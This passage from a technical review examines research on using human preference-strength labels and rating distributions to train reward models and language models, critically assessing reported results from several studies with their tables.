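People's own answers were noisy. When the same question came up twice, a person's answer changed by 1.54 points on average. The average change ranged from 0.45 points for the most consistent person to 4.18 for the least. Some answers were also hypothetical. For example, the instructions told people without children to imagine having them when answering a question about school fees.

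Nineteen people are a small sample of a population. If a population splits evenly on a question, the share giving either answer in a random group of 19 is typically off by about 11 percentage points. The network was also trained and tested on the same 19 people, so part of its advantage may come from learning that group's habits. Testing it on a third group would show how much of the advantage carries over to other people.

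The experiment doesn't test any method between plain averaging and a neural network. Estimating each person's offset with shrinkage and subtracting it before averaging might achieve much of the saving without an output group. Kagrecha and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown an advantage for methods that learn without the output group's answers.

They didn't train a reward model either. They assume that two reward models trained on equally accurate summaries of opinion will perform equally well, which is plausible but untested. Their questions are also about people's own lives and attitudes, not chatbot responses.

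### Reward models with more than one score

Even an accurate estimate of the population distribution is of limited use to a reward model that can give each response only one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore train reward models that output a distribution of scores. In one version, each response has a mean and a variance, and the chance that a rater prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

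Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which plays the same role as the logistic curve in Bradley-Terry. Another version outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores.

They tested the idea on Anthropic's comparisons, where half the labels favoured the more helpful response and half the less harmful one. A language model had relabelled a random half of the data with the opposite goal, so that the reward model couldn't infer the goal from the prompt. The mean-and-variance model detected that something other than the response was affecting the labels. It attributed 53% of the variation in scores to the responses on the mixed data, compared with 89% on helpfulness labels alone and 77% on harmlessness labels alone.

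The extra information also helped in choosing responses. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. The ten-score model did so 32% of the time by its mean score, but only 13% of the time by a pessimistic score from the bottom 1% of each distribution. The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, and it may be easier to detect than disagreement that comes from differences of taste.

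The same split vote can arise from different variances. A 70–30 split fits a difference in means of 0.52 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or a difference of 1.05 with a standard deviation of 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on the share of raters who prefer each response, and also on a score for each response on its own, sorted into three classes. The score can come from people, a language model or another reward model. Graded ratings of single responses could thus supply information that comparisons lack.

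*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several reward models instead of one. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the weighted share of models that score A above B equals the share of people who prefer A. In the three-group example, three models with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, each ranking responses as one group does, exactly match the split in people's preferences on every pair.

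Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can reach an average squared error of ε with a number of models proportional to 1/ε, rather than one for every rater. But finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is computationally hard, even with a single prompt and exact knowledge of every split, so they use an approximate method that adds one model at a time.

A calibrated set of models doesn't reveal the real groups. The splits in the example would be the same if 50% of people ranked the responses A > B > C, 10% ranked them A > C > B, and 40% ranked them B > C > A. The method also ignores preference strength.

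Some models output a distribution that is largely unrelated to how people's opinions vary. *Z-Reward* (2026), a paper on text-to-image generation, trains mostly on one human score per image. Its predicted distribution represents the model's uncertainty about nearby scores, which the paper distinguishes from an observed spread of raters' scores. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares its distributions with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, and finds that the predicted distributions have several peaks more often when raters disagree strongly.

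### Automated raters that predict a split

Developers also use language models as automated raters, and several recent projects train them to predict how people's ratings would be distributed. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the distribution of human labels for each item and compared them with models trained only on the most common label.

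On 1-to-5 ratings of news summaries, training on distributions reduced KL divergence from 0.74 to 0.52 for one model and from 0.59 to 0.51 for another. KL divergence measures how far a predicted distribution is from the observed one, with 0 for a perfect match. The models' accuracy at picking the most common label rose by less than two percentage points, so a developer who looks only at agreement with the majority would miss most of the improvement.

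A few ratings give only a rough picture of the population. To keep a model from overfitting to the particular people who answered, Chen and colleagues also train it on slightly altered distributions, chosen to be as difficult for the model as possible. This step reduced the first model's error on summaries from 0.64 to 0.52.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, show how a model can learn a probability from single labels. The model states a probability p that response B is better, and reinforcement learning gives it this reward:

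reward = 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the rater preferred B and 0 otherwise

If 70% of raters prefer B, a model that always predicts 1 earns an average reward of 0.70, while one that predicts 0.7 earns 0.79, the highest possible. Training doesn't require more than one rating of the same pair, provided the model can learn from similar pairs.

They compared two ways to use 50,000 labels. The first used 50,000 pairs with one label each and trained the model with the reward above. The second used 5,000 pairs with ten labels each and trained the model to write out the observed share. The mean squared error of the predicted probabilities was lower with single labels, at 0.076 against 0.097 for one model and 0.089 against 0.114 for another. This suggests that a developer should prefer more pairs to more raters per pair, but the two plans used different training methods, which could explain some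 of the difference.

All of these labels came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers told to play a randomly chosen persona each time. Ten runs of one language model may divide very differently from ten people. The researchers also tested their models on a dataset with three human judgments per item, and one of the models matched the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But that test used only the majority label, so it doesn't show whether the predicted probabilities match how people divide.

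*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) trains on individual human ratings, including those in HelpSteer2. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small add-on that adjusts the model's internal representation at one layer. For ordinal ratings, the loss again covers every cut on the scale, but uses squared error instead of log loss. On 11 sets of ordinal ratings, training with this loss matched the human distribution better than training with a loss that ignores the order of the grades.

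The table shows the distance between predicted and human distributions, where 0 is a perfect match and 0.83 is the maximum:

| Method | HelpSteer2 helpfulness | Average of 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted model | 0.542 | 0.565 |
| Best method that only recalibrates the output | 0.448 | 0.377 |
| *Human-Residual Steering* | 0.432 | 0.352 |

Recalibrating the model's output is much simpler and gives most of the improvement. The remaining distance between the predictions and the ratings also overstates the error, because even the true distribution wouldn't exactly match a handful of ratings. If a population splits evenly between two grades and three people rate the item, a perfect prediction would still be about 0.21 away from their ratings on average.

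A developer can combine these predictions with human ratings to estimate how people would judge a whole set of responses. When people rated 10% of the items, adding the adjusted model's predictions made the estimates as precise as collecting 38% to 39% more human ratings would have. The unadjusted model's predictions helped little or made the estimates worse. Lyu and colleagues found limited transfer between benchmarks in early tests, so a developer would probably need to collect human ratings for each new kind of judgment.

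## Training experiments with human graded labels

Developers who pay for preference strength labels hope the labels will improve the reward model, the language model trained with it, or both. Most studies measure only the reward model's pair accuracy (the share of test pairs it ranks correctly), which is cheaper than testing the language model. But higher pair accuracy doesn't always produce a better language model.

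### Early results

Robotics researchers experimented with preference strength before chatbot developers made much use of it. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), Nils Wilde and colleagues let people move a slider between two robot trajectories instead of choosing one, and their user studies suggested that robots learned more effectively this way. *ResponseRank* notes, however, that such answers take people more effort.

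Meta's developers removed the margin term in *Llama 2*'s reward model loss when they trained Llama 3, because its slight benefit shrank as they collected more data. This fits the argument, based on the proofs, that finer labels should help most when labels are scarce.

Wang and colleagues made the first comparison in which every reward model learned from the same prompts and responses. They started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and measured pair accuracy on RewardBench. They also tried starting the Bradley-Terry models from the finished regression model:

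| Loss | Usual start | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% | – |
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4% | – |

The margin left the total in the first column nearly unchanged because it raised accuracy on safety pairs from 90.5% to 94.6% but lowered accuracy on reasoning pairs from 97.9% to 94.8%.

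The scaled loss scored higher than the plain one on RewardBench from both starting points, by 1.2 and 1.0 points. The lead is believable but small, since RewardBench has only 2,985 pairs and the sampling of pairs alone gives each score a typical error of at least half a point. Regression on helpfulness did just as well without using any direct comparisons, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as the loss uses everything the raters recorded.

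The strength labels in this test are also better than most. Each is the average of three ratings that agree on which item is better, so the result may not hold for a dataset with only one rating per pair.

Wang and colleagues then tested the effect on language models using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. A response's reward is the change in its probability relative to the model before training, so the plain, margin and scaled losses all have DPO versions.

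| Training method | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Margin DPO | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled DPO | 41.0 | 52.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with REINFORCE | 57.6 | 85.0 |

The numbers are win rates judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The differences between the three DPO versions are well within the margin of error, which is about 1.7 points on AlpacaEval and 2.7 on Arena Hard. The reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and REINFORCE both used the best reward model. Switching between them changed the results far more than preference strength did in the DPO versions.

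### Learned thresholds against simpler losses

Afsharrad and colleagues compared six losses that use strength. They trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another benchmark of response pairs. That gives 12 comparisons. The averages below are over the six models trained with each loss:

| Loss | Times best | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average |
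|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 7 | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Scaled | 2 | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Margin | 1 | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| All-threshold | 1 | 75.3% | 60.7% |
| Soft label | 1 | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordered logit, asymmetric | 0 | 75.1% | 60.1% |

The symmetric ordered logit has the best record, but its lead over the best simple loss averages only one to two points. In four of its seven wins, it beat the runner-up by a point or less. The result also depends on the base model. With Mistral, the symmetric ordered logit won only one of four comparisons, and the scaled loss beat it on RewardBench with both datasets.

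Every run used the same random seed, so the tables don't show how much scores vary from seed to seed. The ordered logit may also have had a tuning advantage. Afsharrad and colleagues chose its threshold penalty separately for each model and dataset, but the search settings they list include no alternative margins, weights or soft labels.

A bigger gap is that the main tables don't include a plain Bradley-Terry model. They show which way of using preference strength works best, but a developer deciding whether to collect it needs to know how well a model does without it.

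### Predicting strength

The ordered logit can also predict raters' grades. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it was exactly right 29.7% of the time and within one level 72.5% of the time.

About 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs have an overall preference of 0, and another 33% have a slight preference. A model that always answered "about equal" would therefore be exactly right on about 22% of pairs and within one level on about 55%. The ordered logit, at 29.7% exact, has learned something about preference strength, though less than it would seem from comparing its raw percentages with chance across seven grades. On HelpSteer3, the ordered logit did better, with about 55% exact and 85% within one level.

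Afsharrad and colleagues then tested whether a developer could get the same ability by training with a simpler loss and fitting thresholds to the finished model. These models predicted the exact level 11% to 16% of the time and came within one level 37% to 49% of the time. Always answering "about equal" would have scored better, which suggests a problem with the procedure.

The likely cause is that the researchers fitted the thresholds on the same pairs they had used to train the reward models. A reward model separates its training pairs more cleanly than new ones, so thresholds that suit the training pairs may be wrong for new pairs. The margin model, for instance, came within one level on 77.8% of training pairs but only 48.7% of held-out pairs. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs would be a fairer test of whether the developer needs to learn them during training.

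### Do the errors get smaller, or just the rewards?

Afsharrad and colleagues compare the ordered logit with plain Bradley-Terry only on the size of errors, which they measure as the gap between the two scores when a reward model ranks a RewardBench pair the wrong way round. The average error was 3.83 for plain Bradley-Terry and 0.50 for the ordered logit, which is 87% lower.

Much of this fall could come from a change of units. Dividing every score from the plain model by 7.6 would also cut its average error by 87%, without changing how it ranks any pair. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordered logit's rewards within a few units, but the plain model has no similar constraint. The largest errors shrank by about the same factor as the average, from around 20 to around 2.5, as we would expect if the whole scale had shrunk. Dividing each model's errors by its typical gap on correctly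 ranked pairs would show how much of the fall comes from scale.

The units have some meaning because the logistic curve converts a score gap into a probability. The plain model's gap of 3.83 corresponds to a 98% probability for the wrong answer, while a gap of 0.50 corresponds to 62%. The plain model is therefore overconfident, but a developer can correct this without graded labels by dividing all the scores by a constant chosen on held-out comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the developer also sets the weight of the reward separately.

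The number of errors also fell, from 433 to 282, which a change of units can't explain. This is better evidence for using strength, but it comes from one pair of models. The 282 is also hard to reconcile with the main table, where the accuracies imply well over 300 errors for the ordered logit, given the number of pairs in each RewardBench category. It may come from a different version of the model.

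### Noise added to the labels

Afsharrad and colleagues also retrained the ordered logit on HelpSteer2 labels they had deliberately corrupted. In one test they moved labels one level up or down with equal probability, and in the other they replaced labels with a random choice from the seven grades.

| Share of labels changed | RewardBench, shifted | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, shifted | RM-Bench, random |
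|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 65.5% | 59.7% |
| All | 84.6% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 45.2% |

Shifting labels by one level did little harm, even when it affected every label. A shift can turn "slightly better" into a tie or into "better", but it can't make the other response the winner. The shifts also average to zero, except at the ends of the scale, where a label can move only inwards.

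The researchers call this noise systematic and compare it to raters who consistently overestimate or underestimate strength, but each label moves in a random direction. The noise is more like that of a rater who wavers between neighbouring grades, as Chloe does, though her wavering can also reverse a preference. To imitate Dev, who exaggerates every time, the researchers would have to assign the labels to raters and push all the labels of some raters outwards. Thresholds that all raters share can't correct for such a mixture of habits.

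Replacing labels with random grades produces labels like those from Finn, who clicks without reading. Three of the seven grades favour the wrong response, so replacing a quarter of the labels reverses about 11% of the preferences. This lowered the RewardBench score by 3.9 points but did not lower the RM-Bench score. Real careless raters may do more damage because they can supply most of the labels on some prompts. The test spreads random labels evenly over the data.

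Neither test covers a bias that many raters share, such as a preference for long answers. The tests also don't show whether graded labels make training more or less robust, because neither included a plain Bradley-Terry model for comparison.

The shifted labels also give a rough idea of how much chance affects a single run's score. The model with all its labels shifted scored 3.8 points higher on RewardBench than the model with 75% shifted. Shifting more labels shouldn't improve a model, so most of that difference is probably chance. The difference is larger than almost all of the ordered logit's leads over the runner-up in the main comparison.

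### Ranking each rater's own preferences

*ResponseRank* compares each rater's grades only with that rater's other grades, which avoids the problem of raters using the scale differently. It assumes only that when a rater calls one preference clear and another slight, the first is stronger.

Suppose the reward model gives Ana's clear preference a score gap of d1 and her slight preference a gap of d2. The method puts the two in order of strength, adds a fixed value of 0 at the end, and calculates how probable the model makes that order:

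P(order) = e^d1 / (e^d1 + e^d2 + 1) × e^d2 / (e^d2 + 1)

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the clear preference has a gap of 2 and the slight one a gap of 1, the probability is 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, the probability is 0.22 and the loss is 1.53. The plain Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases. The second fraction in the formula is sigmoid(d2), so a list with a single preference gives the Bradley-Terry loss.

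If Dev labels every preference "clear", his grades don't rank his preferences by strength, so they have no effect on the size of the gaps. The downside is that the method learns nothing from him about strength.

The researchers tested three sources of strength on MultiPref, where four people judged each pair and marked each preference as slight or clear. They trained each version 30 times on different splits of the data and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark:

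- Agreement among the four raters raised accuracy by 3.0 points over plain Bradley-Terry, and matched its final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs.
- The strength that each rater stated raised it by 0.6 points, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.41).
- Response time, on the theory that people decide faster when a preference is strong, did poorly.

MultiPref also asked raters to explain their choices and judge several qualities, so the time they took may be a poor measure of how easily they decided.

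The result for stated strength is disappointing for anyone hoping that asking raters "by how much" would be worth the extra effort. But it may understate the value of a longer scale, because a scale with only two grades, slight and clear, can't rank a rater's preferences by strength when they receive the same grade. Individual grades are also noisy.

Agreement among raters worked much better, but it requires several ratings of every pair. It also doesn't measure strength of preference, since raters may all agree on a trivial difference. A plain Bradley-Terry model trained on all four votes separately would use much of the same information and would have been a useful comparison.

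Part of the method's benefit did not come from information about preference strength. On held-out MultiPref pairs, a version with randomly ordered preferences beat the plain model after both had trained for the usual time, so the ranking loss seems to reduce overfitting by itself. But on RewardBench 2, only informative strength signals helped.

The researchers didn't train a chatbot with any of these reward models. They did train agents for simulated robots and driving, using strength signals from the simulator. The agents generally improved, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

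### Margins that depend on the prompt

A second way to limit noise is to trust the grades less on some prompts than on others. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the human strength labels in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and turn them into margins proportional to 1, 2 and 3. They then divide the difference between the language model's reward gap and the margin by a number q, which depends on the prompt:

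loss = −log sigmoid((reward gap − margin) / q)

Suppose the reward gap is 1 and the label "much better" requires a margin of 3. With q = 0.5, the loss widens the gap at a rate of 1.96. With q = 2, the rate is 0.37. Both prompts have the same target margin, but the one with q = 2 has much less influence on training.

Estimating q takes several steps:

1. Split the prompts into five groups.
2. Train five trial models with ordinary margins, leaving out one group each time.
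3. Use each trial model to calculate reward gaps for the prompts it hasn't seen.
4. Train a small network to predict q from the prompt, within the limits 0.5 and 2. A prompt tends to get a high q if the trial models' gaps fall short of the margins.
5. Freeze the network and train the final language model.

A high q may mean that the raters' grades were unreliable, that the prompt is hard, or that the trial models are bad at it. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish between these explanations. They also prove that a single pair of responses isn't enough to determine a prompt's q. Most of their prompts have only one pair, so the network pools similar prompts to estimate q.

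The best version also divides each response's reward by its length. The table shows how often a separate reward model preferred the trained model's answers to those of plain DPO, on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts:

| Method | Uses human strength | 1-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary margins | Yes | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Margins with learned q | Yes | 55.9% | 55.8% |
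| SimPO, which corrects for length | No | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Margins with length correction, q = 1 | Yes | – | 56.6% |
| Margins with length correction and learned q | Yes | 61.5% | 65.3% |

Ordinary margins made no detectable difference for the small model and a modest difference for the larger one. The full method did much better. With it, the larger model won 21.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4.1, compared with 16.4% with plain DPO.

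It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from the human grades. For the larger model, SimPO, which ignores strength, did better than three of the four methods that used the grades. The learned scale does matter, since setting q to 1 lowers the win rate from 65.3% to 56.6%. The main comparisons don't include the matching test for strength, which would remove the margins but keep the length correction and the learned q. All results come from one random seed, and no people judged the answers.

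Khorasani and colleagues also checked whether strength predicts agreement. They took HelpSteer3 pairs with at least three raters, set one rater aside, and kept the cases where the others all preferred the same response. When the others' average strength was at most 1.5, the rater set aside agreed with them 96.35% of the time. When it was higher, that rater agreed in all 3,929 cases.

Such perfect agreement probably reflects filtering more than the raters' judgments. Wang and colleagues filtered the earlier dataset so that the three answers kept for a pair never span more than two points. A rater therefore can't disagree with two others whose average strength is above 1.5. If two raters say 2, for example, the third must have said at least 1. The published counts are exactly what we would expect if HelpSteer3 went through the same filter.

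### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose to drop the grades and ask for a different judgment. A rater sees two preferences, such as "A is better than B" and "C is better than D", and says which is stronger. The training method then uses the reward gap of the weaker preference as a margin for the stronger one:

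loss = −log sigmoid(gap of the stronger preference − gap of the weaker preference)

Training could lower this loss by shrinking or even reversing the weaker preference, so the method treats the weaker gap as a fixed number during each update. It also limits the margin to between 0 and 10 and calculates it with a slowly changing copy of the model, because training was otherwise unstable.

Like comparing responses instead of scoring them, the approach limits noise because nobody has to decide what "much better" means. But a human rater would have to read two prompts and four responses for each judgment, and we don't know how reliable those judgments would be. The strength labels in these experiments came from language models. In the first experiment, the researchers compared scores that language models had given to responses in the UltraFeedback dataset. In the second, GPT-4.1-mini judged which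 of two preferences was stronger.

They tried two ways of choosing the preferences to compare. One picks them at random, so that strong preferences appear more often as the stronger of the two. The other gives every preference equal coverage as the stronger one. The table shows pair accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback data, and how often a larger reward model preferred the trained model's answers to those of plain DPO:

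| Method | Accuracy, labels from scores | Win rate, labels from scores | Accuracy, GPT-4.1-mini labels | Win rate, GPT-4.1-mini labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | – | 62.8% | – |
| Margin DPO | 71.9% | 61.3% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Scaled DPO | 72.1% | 53.7% | 64.0% | 50.7% |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Compared preferences, equal coverage | 80.0% | 57.8% | – | – |

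Margin and scaled DPO used the UltraFeedback scores in both experiments.

Here, pair accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the trained model. Equal coverage gave by far the highest accuracy but a lower win rate than random selection. With GPT-4.1-mini's labels, scaled DPO had the highest accuracy but the lowest win rate.

Chittepu and colleagues explain that equal coverage teaches the model to get more of the weak preferences right at the expense of the strong ones. Pair accuracy weights all mistakes equally, but serious mistakes do more damage to a chatbot's performance. The win rates depend on an automated judge, which agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of a sample of prompts. On AlpacaEval, random selection again beat margin DPO, by 14.2% to 12.4% in the first experiment and 11.1% to 10.4% in the second, but each figure has an uncertainty of about one point.

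The benefit was larger when data were scarce. With only 7,500 preferences, random selection won 71% of comparisons against plain DPO, and margin DPO won 60%. With about 60,000, the two were nearly level. Meta's developers reported the same pattern for their margin.

Tests with deliberately wrong labels raise doubts about why the method works. The accuracy of the equal-coverage version rose slightly as the researchers flipped more labels at random, even though flipping half of them removed all information about which preference was stronger. Its eight-point lead in accuracy must therefore come mostly from something other than that information, perhaps from how it selects its training examples.

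The win rates are harder to interpret. They fell as the share of random flips rose, which suggests that strength labels help the trained model. But in another test, the researchers flipped labels more often when two preferences were close in strength. At the highest noise level, even two preferences whose score gaps differed by five points would get the wrong label 42% of the time. Random selection still had a win rate of 59%, compared with 56% at the lowest noise level. Chittepu and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the model didn't need accurate strength labels.

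### How extra grades can mislead training

A finer scale can also cause problems later, when the language model trains on the reward model's scores. *CoRPO* explains one such problem, in training that uses automatic rewards instead of human ratings. The researchers trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to rate, on a four-point scale, how confident it was that solutions to coding and maths problems were correct.

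GRPO, a popular algorithm, samples several attempts at the same prompt and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then trains the model to make attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose four attempts are all wrong, and a grader gives them −2, −2, −2 and −1. Their average is −1.75, so the last attempt is 0.75 above average and training makes it more likely, even though it is wrong. With only two grades, right and wrong, all four attempts would get the same reward and none would become more likely. The paper keeps the finer grades but compares each attempt with the average or the pass mark, whichever is higher. If the pass mark is 0, the last attempt is 1 below it and becomes less likely.

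Noise in the grades would make this worse, because the attempt with the highest grade may just be the one the grader overrated. In its usual form, the algorithm also divides differences in grade by the group's spread, so a trivial difference between bad answers can produce a large update.

The problem arises when a task has a pass mark, as maths and coding tasks do. Questions of taste, like the necklace prompt, have no pass mark, and the developer does want to make the better of two mediocre answers more likely.
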